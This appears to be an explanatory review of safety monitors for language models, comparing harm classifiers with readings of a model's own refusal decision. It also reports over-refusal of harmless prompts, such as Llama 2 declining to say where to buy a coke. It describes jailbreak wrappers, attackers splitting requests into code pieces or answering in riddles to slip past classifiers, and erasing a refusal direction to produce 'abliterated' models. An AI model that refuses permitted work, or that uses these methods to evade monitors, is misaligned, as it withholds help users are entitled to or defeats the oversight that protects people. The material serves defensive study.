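# Monitoring a Model's Own Compliance Decision versus Classifying Request Content

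## The request, the model's reading of it, and its decision

A safety monitor for a large language model scores each user request and flags those that score high enough. A content classifier is a monitor that estimates whether a request is harmful, using either its text or the numbers the model computes while processing it. Other monitors use those internal numbers to estimate whether the model is about to refuse or comply with the request. The two approaches usually agree on openly harmful requests, since current models refuse most of them. They can disagree when a model refuses a harmless request or helps with a harmful one, and the second case worries operators most.

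### Refusal training, jailbreaks and monitors

A language model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it for conversation by showing it example exchanges and adjusting it so that the replies people prefer become more probable. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) say the resulting models obey benign requests and refuse harmful ones, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

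Users have found many ways around this training. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Developers have made models harder to jailbreak, though some attempts still succeed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also surrounds Astra with safety classifiers and offline detection. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind runs monitors on its Gemini models because current training methods do not make refusal robust enough. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards, so that the failure of any one does limited damage.

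A user can ask for the same information about making fake invoices in a plain, persuasive or role-play form. The plain form is the bare question "How do I make a fake invoice?" The persuasive form adds a respectable reason for asking. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) gives a real example, a request that opens by claiming that good fraud prevention depends on understanding how fraud works. Google's Gemma-3-12B answered it with a breakdown of common techniques for fabricating invoices. A role-play form would put the question inside a story and give the model a part, such as a crooked bookkeeper training an assistant. The added story is a wrapper, meaning text around a request that changes how the model responds to it.

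### From text to activations

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation. Arditi and colleagues give the standard account of how the model computes this list. The list starts with fixed values for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice. First, attention adds information from the current and earlier positions. Then a small neural network processes the list at that position alone and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token that could come next.

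The activation at a token can depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so an activation in the middle of a request cannot reflect how the request ends.

The model also never receives the user's words alone. Software inserts them into a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The plain invoice request then looks roughly like this, with one token per word for simplicity:

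| Part of the prompt | Token | What the activation can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Template | a marker that opens the user's turn | nothing of the request |
| Request | How, do, I, make, a, fake, invoice | the request up to that word |
| **Last instruction token** | ? | the whole request, for the first time |
| Template | a marker that closes the user's turn | the whole request |
| **Last template token** | a marker that opens the assistant's turn | the whole request; the first word of the reply comes from this state |

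The template tokens after the question mark are identical for every request, so any difference between two requests in the activations at those positions comes from the text before them. The exact tokens vary between model families. For example, when a user switches off step-by-step reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the last template token is at the end of an empty reasoning block.

Much of the research on refusal compares these two positions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their refusal of it. Mishra and colleagues chose the same positions because both exist in every template. They note that the last layer must contain some trace of the decision at the last template token, because the model produces the first word of its reply from there. But they caution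 that a score taken at that position could still carry mostly information about harm, so only a test can settle what a given score measures.

### Harmful text, judged harm and the inclination to refuse

A monitor could track how harmful the request text itself is, which depends on the policy used to judge it. Policies differ. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. Of the more than 50 models they tested, only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice. A text guard, a separate language model such as Llama Guard 3 that labels requests safe or unsafe, estimates harmfulness without access to the model it protects.

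A monitor could instead use the protected model's activations to score how harmful the model judges a request to be. This score, called a harm reading, can be wrong about the request, just as a text guard can.

The remaining candidate is the model's inclination to refuse, and a score for it is a decision reading. Before the model writes a reply, it assigns a probability to each possible first word, and the combined probability of openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" is one crude measure of this inclination. Neither "decision" nor "judgment" here implies a conscious choice. The inclination does not fix the outcome, because a model that samples its words at random may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

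Gemma-3-12B answered the persuasive invoice request, which a careful human reader would probably call harmful. The decision reading should be low because the model complied, but the harm reading could be high or low. A low harm reading would mean the wording kept the model from representing the harm, while a high one would mean the model represented the harm and complied anyway. Zhao and colleagues report that certain jailbreaks work in the second way, by weakening the refusal signal while leaving the judgment of harm in place.

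An actual monitor's score may mix these signals. Mishra and colleagues write the score *s* that a monitor gives to a request *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *a* · *J*(*x*) + *b* · *P*(*x*) + noise

where *J* is the model's judgment, built from features such as the topic, the act requested and the context, and *P* is its plan, which rises with the probability that it will refuse. The weights *a* and *b* say how much of each the monitor picks up. Nobody can recover them from the score alone, because the model forms its plan from the same request that it judges. Good detection results do not reveal them either. On ordinary data, well-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a monitor that tracked only *P* would look like an excellent detector of harm.

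### Harmful or harmless, refused or answered

Crossing the harmfulness of a request with the model's response gives four cells, and the value of a monitor's flag is different in each.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | The plain request for a fake invoice. The user gets nothing either way, so a flag adds little. | The persuasive version. Only a flag stops the help from reaching the user. |
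| **Harmless request** | "How can I spot a fake invoice?", if the model reacts to the word "fake". A flag repeats the model's mistake. | The same question, answered properly. A flag blocks a useful reply. |

On the top row, Karne (2026) argues in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing, and that the only misses that matter are on requests it would answer. Karne is right about any single request, since the refusal has already withheld the help, but the catch may still help later. A user who meets a refusal may rephrase and try again, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Flags on refused requests could contribute to that assessment.

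Many prompts fall in the top right cell. Mishra and colleagues gave fifteen open models the same 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts. Each model refused between 198 and 340 of the harmful prompts and appeared to answer the remaining 70 to 212. They also each refused between 23 and 123 of the harmless prompts.

The word "appeared" matters in that count because researchers draw the line between refusing and answering in different ways. Mishra and colleagues searched a single reply per prompt for phrases from a fixed list. This takes little compute but is sometimes wrong. The search counted helpful answers from one small model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as refusals because they opened with "As an AI", and it missed refusals in which Qwen2.5-3B steered the user elsewhere without using a listed phrase. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilment whenever it directly assists with the unsafe instruction,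 even if it opens with an apology. Karne drew eight replies to each prompt, had other language models judge them, and counted the prompt as answered if at least one reply complied. This standard is strict for the model but sensible for security, because an attacker can ask again.

Refusals of harmless requests, in the lower left cell, are called over-refusals. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and the model declined to help with obtaining drugs. With its original system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation, it fully refused 38% of their safe prompts. Developers cannot easily reduce over-refusal without increasing compliance with harmful requests, or the reverse. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, now mostly superseded, and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often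 a model rejected toxic prompts and how often it rejected safe ones.

### Thresholds, recall, false alarms and AUROC

Most monitors produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold the operator picks. Suppose a monitor scores four harmful requests at 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.30, and five harmless ones at 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful requests, so its recall (the share of harmful requests it catches) is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 40%.

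AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in eighteen of the twenty possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90.

Now suppose that the model would have refused the three harmful requests with high scores and answered the one at 0.30. Overall recall is an average of the recall on refused and on answered requests, weighted by how common each is:

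0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 0% = 75%

The monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 and catches three in four harmful requests at the 0.5 threshold, but the model would have refused every request the monitor stops anyway. Karne therefore reports recall separately for requests the model answered.

Any monitor can catch more by flagging more, so a fair comparison holds false alarms equal. Karne sets each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. Mishra and colleagues count the model's own refusals as flags from a competing monitor, and set each threshold so that the monitor flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. In their main test, the model typically refused about 24 of 536 harmless prompts, which is a small number for setting a threshold.

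Operators work with far lower rates than these because nearly all of their traffic is harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's newer monitoring system flags 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Where Anthropic feared misuse more, it has accepted blocking many more legitimate requests. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

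### Four common test sets

Four public collections supply many of the prompts that researchers need to fill every cell. SORRY-Bench contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 categories, and 8,800 rewordings that apply twenty changes of style, persuasion, language or encoding to each instruction. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompt-response pairs that covers harmful and harmless requests, each in a direct and a jailbreak-style form. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as questions about killing time or killing weeds, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench has 80,000 safe prompts that models are likely to refuse, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts for detecting models that answer everything.

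## Classifiers that judge the content of a request

Content classifiers learn from requests that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, regardless of how the protected model responds to them. *PGuard*, a 2026 paper on monitors for models that handle both images and text, distinguishes external guardrails, which run a separate safety model, from native ones, which use the protected model's own computation. It compares eight external guardrails, most of them text guards, with four native ones.

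### From hazard list to threshold

Developers fine-tune a text guard to judge whether a piece of text is safe. Its prompt contains a task description, a list of hazards and the user's request, and it replies with a verdict. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* covers 13 hazard categories, including violent crimes (S1) and non-violent crimes (S2). For a harmful request, it writes "unsafe" followed by the category code, which would presumably be S2 for the fake invoice.

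The written verdict is all or nothing, so an operator who wants a score has to use the probabilities behind it. The model card for *Llama Guard 3 8B* recommends taking the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score and applying a threshold to it. The log-odds of the two verdicts give nearly the same ranking and spread out the values close to 0 and 1:

score = log( *p*(unsafe) / *p*(safe) ) = *z*(unsafe) − *z*(safe)

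Here *z* is the raw number the guard computes for each token before converting those numbers into probabilities. If a guard gives "unsafe" 20% and "safe" 80% for the persuasive invoice request, the score is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. The guard writes "safe" whenever the score is below zero, but an operator with a threshold of −2 would still flag this request.

The threshold implied by a guard's own verdicts can work poorly on unfamiliar text. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested several guards on cases involving data protection, health care, finance and other regulated areas. In their paper, "compliance" means obeying a stated rule, not a model complying with a user. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its verdicts had an F1 score of only 0.158. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall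 and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is low when either one is low.) Resetting the threshold with a few labelled examples raised F1 to 0.804.

### Fine-tuned guards and written policies

Fine-tuning builds a particular policy into a guard. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million labelled examples, using nine categories of harmful request, including copyright violation and jailbreak attempts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow. To find such content, the team trained a stricter and a looser model on half of the data, then labelled as controversial the examples in the other half on which the two disagreed. Operators can treat controversial requests as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

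Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on the choice of mode because public test sets follow different policies. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode. On Aegis, strict mode does better, with 91.4% against 76.0%. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives average F1 scores over seven English sets of prompts of 79.4% for Llama Guard 3 8B, 85.8% for WildGuard (an open 7-billion-parameter guard) and 90.0% for Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard average uses whichever mode did better on each set. With either mode held fixed, it is about 86%, level with WildGuard.

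OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy along with the text to classify, and reasons step by step before it gives a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. A developer who changes the policy must therefore retrain such a classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard only needs to edit the written policy. The reasoning takes a lot of compute. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of total compute on a similar internal tool, and it uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the tool to examine. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

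A guard that is given a policy may not apply it. In the study by Sadhu and colleagues, one rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and in the matching case the company kept the data for 400 days. When the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with another, detection accuracy stayed the same for every guard and probe they tested. This is unsurprising for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which do not receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it and identified the governing clause 91 to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided this problem, which favours OpenAI's design when policies change often.

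### Probes trained on harm labels

A probe replaces the separate guard with a very small classifier on the protected model's activations. The simplest version is logistic regression:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the predicted probabilities to the harm labels as closely as possible, and leaves the protected model unchanged.

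The designer must also decide how to combine the activations at different tokens. Averaging works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a 20-token harmful instruction, and that *w* · *h* + *b* is 5 at each harmful token and −1 everywhere else. The average is −0.88, which looks harmless. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily:

score = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*v* · *y*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *y*ₖ)

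Here *y*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, usually after a small neural network has processed it. The learned list *v* determines what each token contributes to the score, and *q* determines how much weight that contribution gets. If *q* · *y* is 4 at the harmful tokens and 0 elsewhere, each harmful token counts about 55 times as much as an ordinary one, and the score in the example rises to about 2.2. In practice, several such units, called heads, run in parallel, and the probe adds their results.

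SIREN combines layers as well as tokens. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, first average the activations over all tokens and train a separate linear probe at every layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. At each layer they keep the entries with the largest weights, just enough of them to make up a set share of the total, such as 60%. They then multiply the entries from layer *l* by

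α(*l*) = (*f*(*l*) − *f*min) / (*f*max − *f*min)

where *f*(*l*) is the F1 score of that layer's probe on held-out data, so the best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. A small neural network makes the final judgment from all the entries together. Single-layer probes on one 4-billion-parameter model peaked at an F1 of about 79% in the middle layers, and combining the layers added roughly 8 points.

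Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with text guards built from the same base models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SIREN averaged an F1 of 86.3% over seven test sets, against 77.0% for Llama Guard 3. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gap was smaller, 86.7% against 83.4%. SIREN had an advantage because it trained on the training portions of all seven sets and could learn each set's criteria for harmful content. It also beat the guards on a set of reasoning traces that it had not trained on. On the regulatory cases of Sadhu and colleagues, which differ greatly from the safety data either model trained on, SIREN's AUROC was 0.697, lower than the small Llama Guard 3's 0.749.

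Probes require little extra computation because the protected model already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a text guard would take about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. SIREN also needs only one pass through a model, and training it on a 4-billion-parameter model took six hours on a single GPU.

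All of these probes are content classifiers, because they are trained to predict a label about the request. So is Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues based on the model's internal signal of harmfulness. Such a probe can work on a model that doesn't refuse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B before and after its training as an assistant. On data similar to their training data, the probes were 99.6% accurate before and 99.5% after. In a model that does refuse, a probe may also pick up some of the model's decision about whether to comply.

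### Systems built at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic turned to probes to save money, because using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained cheaper monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe that used the highest value of a running average of its token scores outperformed a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the protected model, but not one that cost 9% as much. A retrained copy of the model's last layer did about as well as a classifier that cost 25% as much. Some of the test prompts came from attackers who had been targeting other classifiers, so the study could not show how well the probes would work against people trying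 to fool them.

Anthropic ran that kind of test on its next system. The older design used one classifier for requests and another for replies, and attackers had found two ways around it. Some split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words that made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built classifiers that read the request and then the reply as the model writes it. The final version runs a linear probe on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of it, the most suspicious part, to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the Haiku classifier's.

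| System | Compute, relative to older design | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

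A serious jailbreak here is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The saving in compute is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the lowest rate comes from one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. These results also depend partly on reading the reply, so they do not show how well the system would judge requests alone. In a separate test on stored jailbreaks, the probe and the Haiku classifier did better together than either did alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes.

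Google DeepMind's probes screen only the input. Kramár and colleagues trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests for help with ordinary coding and security work. Their results have since guided the deployment of probes in Gemini. The table below gives some of their figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The long test prompts run up to a million tokens, but the probes shown here were trained only on short ones. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

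| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, short security questions | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.53% |
| Probe using each head's highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
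| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 2.04% |

The attention probe fails on long prompts because its score is a weighted average over all tokens. If the 20 harmful tokens of the earlier example were in a prompt of 900,000, even 55 times the normal weight would leave the score at about −0.99. Using the highest-scoring token instead solves that problem, but in a long harmless prompt, one token is more likely to score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues chose to score short windows of tokens. The resulting probe comes close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Every monitor still missed some attacks inside jailbreak wrappers.

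### Trigger words and familiar phrasing

A classifier can fit its training labels by relying on any feature that separates the two groups of examples. If the harmful examples are mostly blunt instructions, it may learn to detect bluntness instead of harm. Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained their basic probe on last-layer activations at the last token, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Its accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% on other collections of harmful prompts.

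They then tested a much simpler naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. These collections are therefore too easy to test whether a probe has learned anything deeper than vocabulary, although the result does not prove that the probes also relied on vocabulary.

A more direct test used GPT-4o to remove the harm from prompts in four collections while keeping their phrasing, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly passed only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts, but they passed 83% to 100% once GPT-4o had changed the phrasing as well. Individual alarming words also caused mistakes. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain such words.

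When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the models classified at least 96.5% correctly in each collection, including harmful collections on which the probes had failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes in general tend to learn superficial patterns, but their experiments support this only for probes trained on data that such patterns were enough to classify. Qwen3Guard's developers had anticipated this shortcut and trained the model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a probe could have ranked new prompts correctly and still failed because all their scores had shifted.

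### Harmful and harmless requests on one topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured ranking and thresholds separately, using 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and similar phrasing, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting malware for an attack, and the other for help analysing the malware after an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each by hand.

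The main probe takes the average activation of 100 harmful requests, subtracts the average of 100 harmless ones, and scores a new request by how far its activation lies in the resulting direction. These training requests came from general collections and covered many topics. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests from the same source, then applied the probe unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs. The ranges below cover five models.

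| Measure | General test requests | 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless twin in 58 of the 70 pairs, but a monitor needs to use the same threshold for every topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, and those about locks score 6 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful lock request also flags the harmless malware request. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

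More flexible probes trained on the same general examples erred in the other direction, flagging at most 21% of the harmless twins but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Classifiers that saw only word or character frequencies were even worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567, so the activation probes had learned something beyond vocabulary.

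Better training data removed much of the problem. Probes trained on some of the matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the others, but a word-frequency classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, so the drafting models may have left verbal clues in the pairs. As a more realistic remedy, Schwarz trained other probes without matched pairs, using about 3,000 requests from 43 categories of harmful and harmless content, and set their thresholds on a separate part of the same collection. On the 70 pairs, these probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the other 380 pairs, they flagged fewer harmless requests, 5% to 14%, but caught as few as 56% of harmful ones.

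## Separate internal signals for harm and refusal

An operator can read harm and refusal separately only if the model represents them separately. Research on this question began with refusal, which is easier to change and measure.

### The refusal direction

Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space controls whether a chat model refuses. They located it with a difference of means. At one layer and one token position, they averaged the activations of a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones:

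*r* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Each combination of layer and template position gives a different *r*. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by testing how well each one removed and induced refusals on other instructions.

Let *u* be the chosen direction scaled to length 1, and *x* any activation. Adding and removing the direction then mean

adding: *x* → *x* + α*u*

removing: *x* → *x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*

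where α sets the strength of the push. Removal subtracts only the part of *x* that lies along *u*. In two dimensions, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (5, 5), the product *x* · *u* is 7, so removal leaves (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). This point has no component left along *u*, while its component at right angles to *u* is the same as before.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Editing a model's weights can make the removal permanent, and people have published versions of many open models edited this way, called "abliterated" models.

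The direction could represent the model's judgment of harm, its inclination to refuse, or a mixture, because the requests behind the two averages differ in both harmfulness and how the model responded. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers had often assumed the direction represents judgment of harm and used it to predict harmfulness.

### Several directions for refusal

One direction may be enough to control refusal even if others are also involved. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger et al. (2025) searched for other directions whose removal also breaks refusal. They required each new direction to be independent of the earlier ones, meaning that removing either one barely changes how strongly the model represents the other. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. The search found several independent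 directions that worked much better than random ones, though each further direction had a weaker effect. Wollschläger et al. note that either the model has few such directions or the search becomes too difficult as the number of requirements grows.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of request, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were similar to one another, as were those for refusals due to missing information or ability.

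Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts, until they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for clarification. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague, unsupported and similar requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds suppressed refusals of every kind. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar selectivity in Gemma-2-9B, where removing features aligned with one category's direction mostly reduced refusals in that category.

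These findings matter less for a monitor of harmful requests, because safety refusals share much of their direction. Wang et al. (2025) also report in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a direction computed in one language works in others. A reading of the model's decision based on safety refusals should therefore cover the cases an operator cares about, even if it misses some refusals made for other reasons. However, none of this work separates the model's inclination to refuse from its judgment that a request is harmful.

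### Sorting requests by harm and by response

Zhao and colleagues separated the harm and refusal signals by studying requests on which the two disagree. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the prompt left out the template tokens that normally follow the user's text. The model has already read the whole request by the last instruction token, so they suspected that it forms its refusal afterwards, while processing the template.

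Zhao and colleagues collected instructions without jailbreak wrappers for all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered. They used the two groups on which the model behaved as intended, refused harmful and answered harmless instructions, as reference clusters. At each layer, they measured which cluster the other two groups were closer to. An answered harmful instruction should be closer to the refused harmful cluster if activations at a token position reflect harm, and closer to the answered harmless cluster if they reflect the response.

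| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

The first column varies with whether the request is harmful, and the second varies with the model's response. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the few tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only position where both groups sorted by harm in every model they tested.

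Zhao and colleagues point out another explanation for the second column, and clustering alone cannot rule it out. The model may answer a harmful instruction because it has misjudged it as harmless, and refuse a harmless one because it has misjudged it as harmful. In that case, the activations at the last template token could still reflect how harmful the model judged the instruction to be, even though that judgment was wrong.

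The first column has a different weakness, which Mishra and colleagues found when they reproduced the experiment on 18 models. To decide which instructions counted as answered for the last instruction token, Zhao and colleagues had run the model without the closing template tokens. Mishra and colleagues found that removing these tokens does reduce refusals, but mostly because the replies stop making sense. A line fitted to their results, which accounts for 88% of the variation, predicts that the refusal rate drops by about one percentage point for a model that remains fully coherent and by 84 points for one that loses all coherence.

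The "harmful but answered" group therefore includes many unhelpful replies. Without the full template, the group grew from 39 instructions to 226 for Llama-3-8B, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 replies to about 23. The model would probably refuse many of the added instructions in normal use, which would help explain why they resemble refused harmful instructions.

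This objection undermines the original labels more than the conclusion. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 models, labelling behaviour with the full template, and still found that scores at the last instruction token depend much less on the model's decision than scores at the last template token.

### Steering and the reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues tested what the signals do by steering, which means adding a direction for each signal to the model's activations. The harm direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. The refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, adding either direction made the model refuse harmless instructions.

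Refusal alone cannot distinguish the two directions, because a model will refuse to give a cake recipe whether it represents the request as harmful or is pushed directly towards the word "Sorry". Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a judgment of harm and a push towards refusal words would lead to different replies.

Their answer was the reply-inversion test. The prompt states what a user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a negative word, the reverse of the usual pattern. If a direction makes a request seem more harmful, adding it should produce "Certainly". If it only promotes words of refusal, adding it should produce "No". The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

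| What the user wants | Without steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In the two columns on the right, the bomb result is more informative than the cake result. The refusal direction left the cake answer at "No", which it already was, so the direction may have had no effect. It changed the bomb answer to "No", whereas a direction that increased judged harm would have pushed the model further towards "Certainly".

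In the earlier experiment, the harm direction made models refuse ordinary harmless instructions, which is evidence that it doesn't merely promote the word "Certainly". A change in how the model judges the request explains both results, while a preference for agreeable words explains only the "Certainly" answers.

Readers of the LessWrong post on the work questioned its terms. One, jamies, argued that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it, so if the refusal direction produces "No" where a real refusal would decline the task, it may not control refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers, and that they had named the direction for its function. They think it makes the model produce whatever words express refusal in the context, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. Asked what would happen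 without the instruction to choose between two words, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No".

The two directions still differ after this exchange, since they push the answer in opposite ways. But the exchange limits what we can infer from using the refusal direction to read the model's decision. The reading may show how close the model is to producing negative or apologetic words, which usually coincides with refusing but need not.

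### What the angles between directions can show

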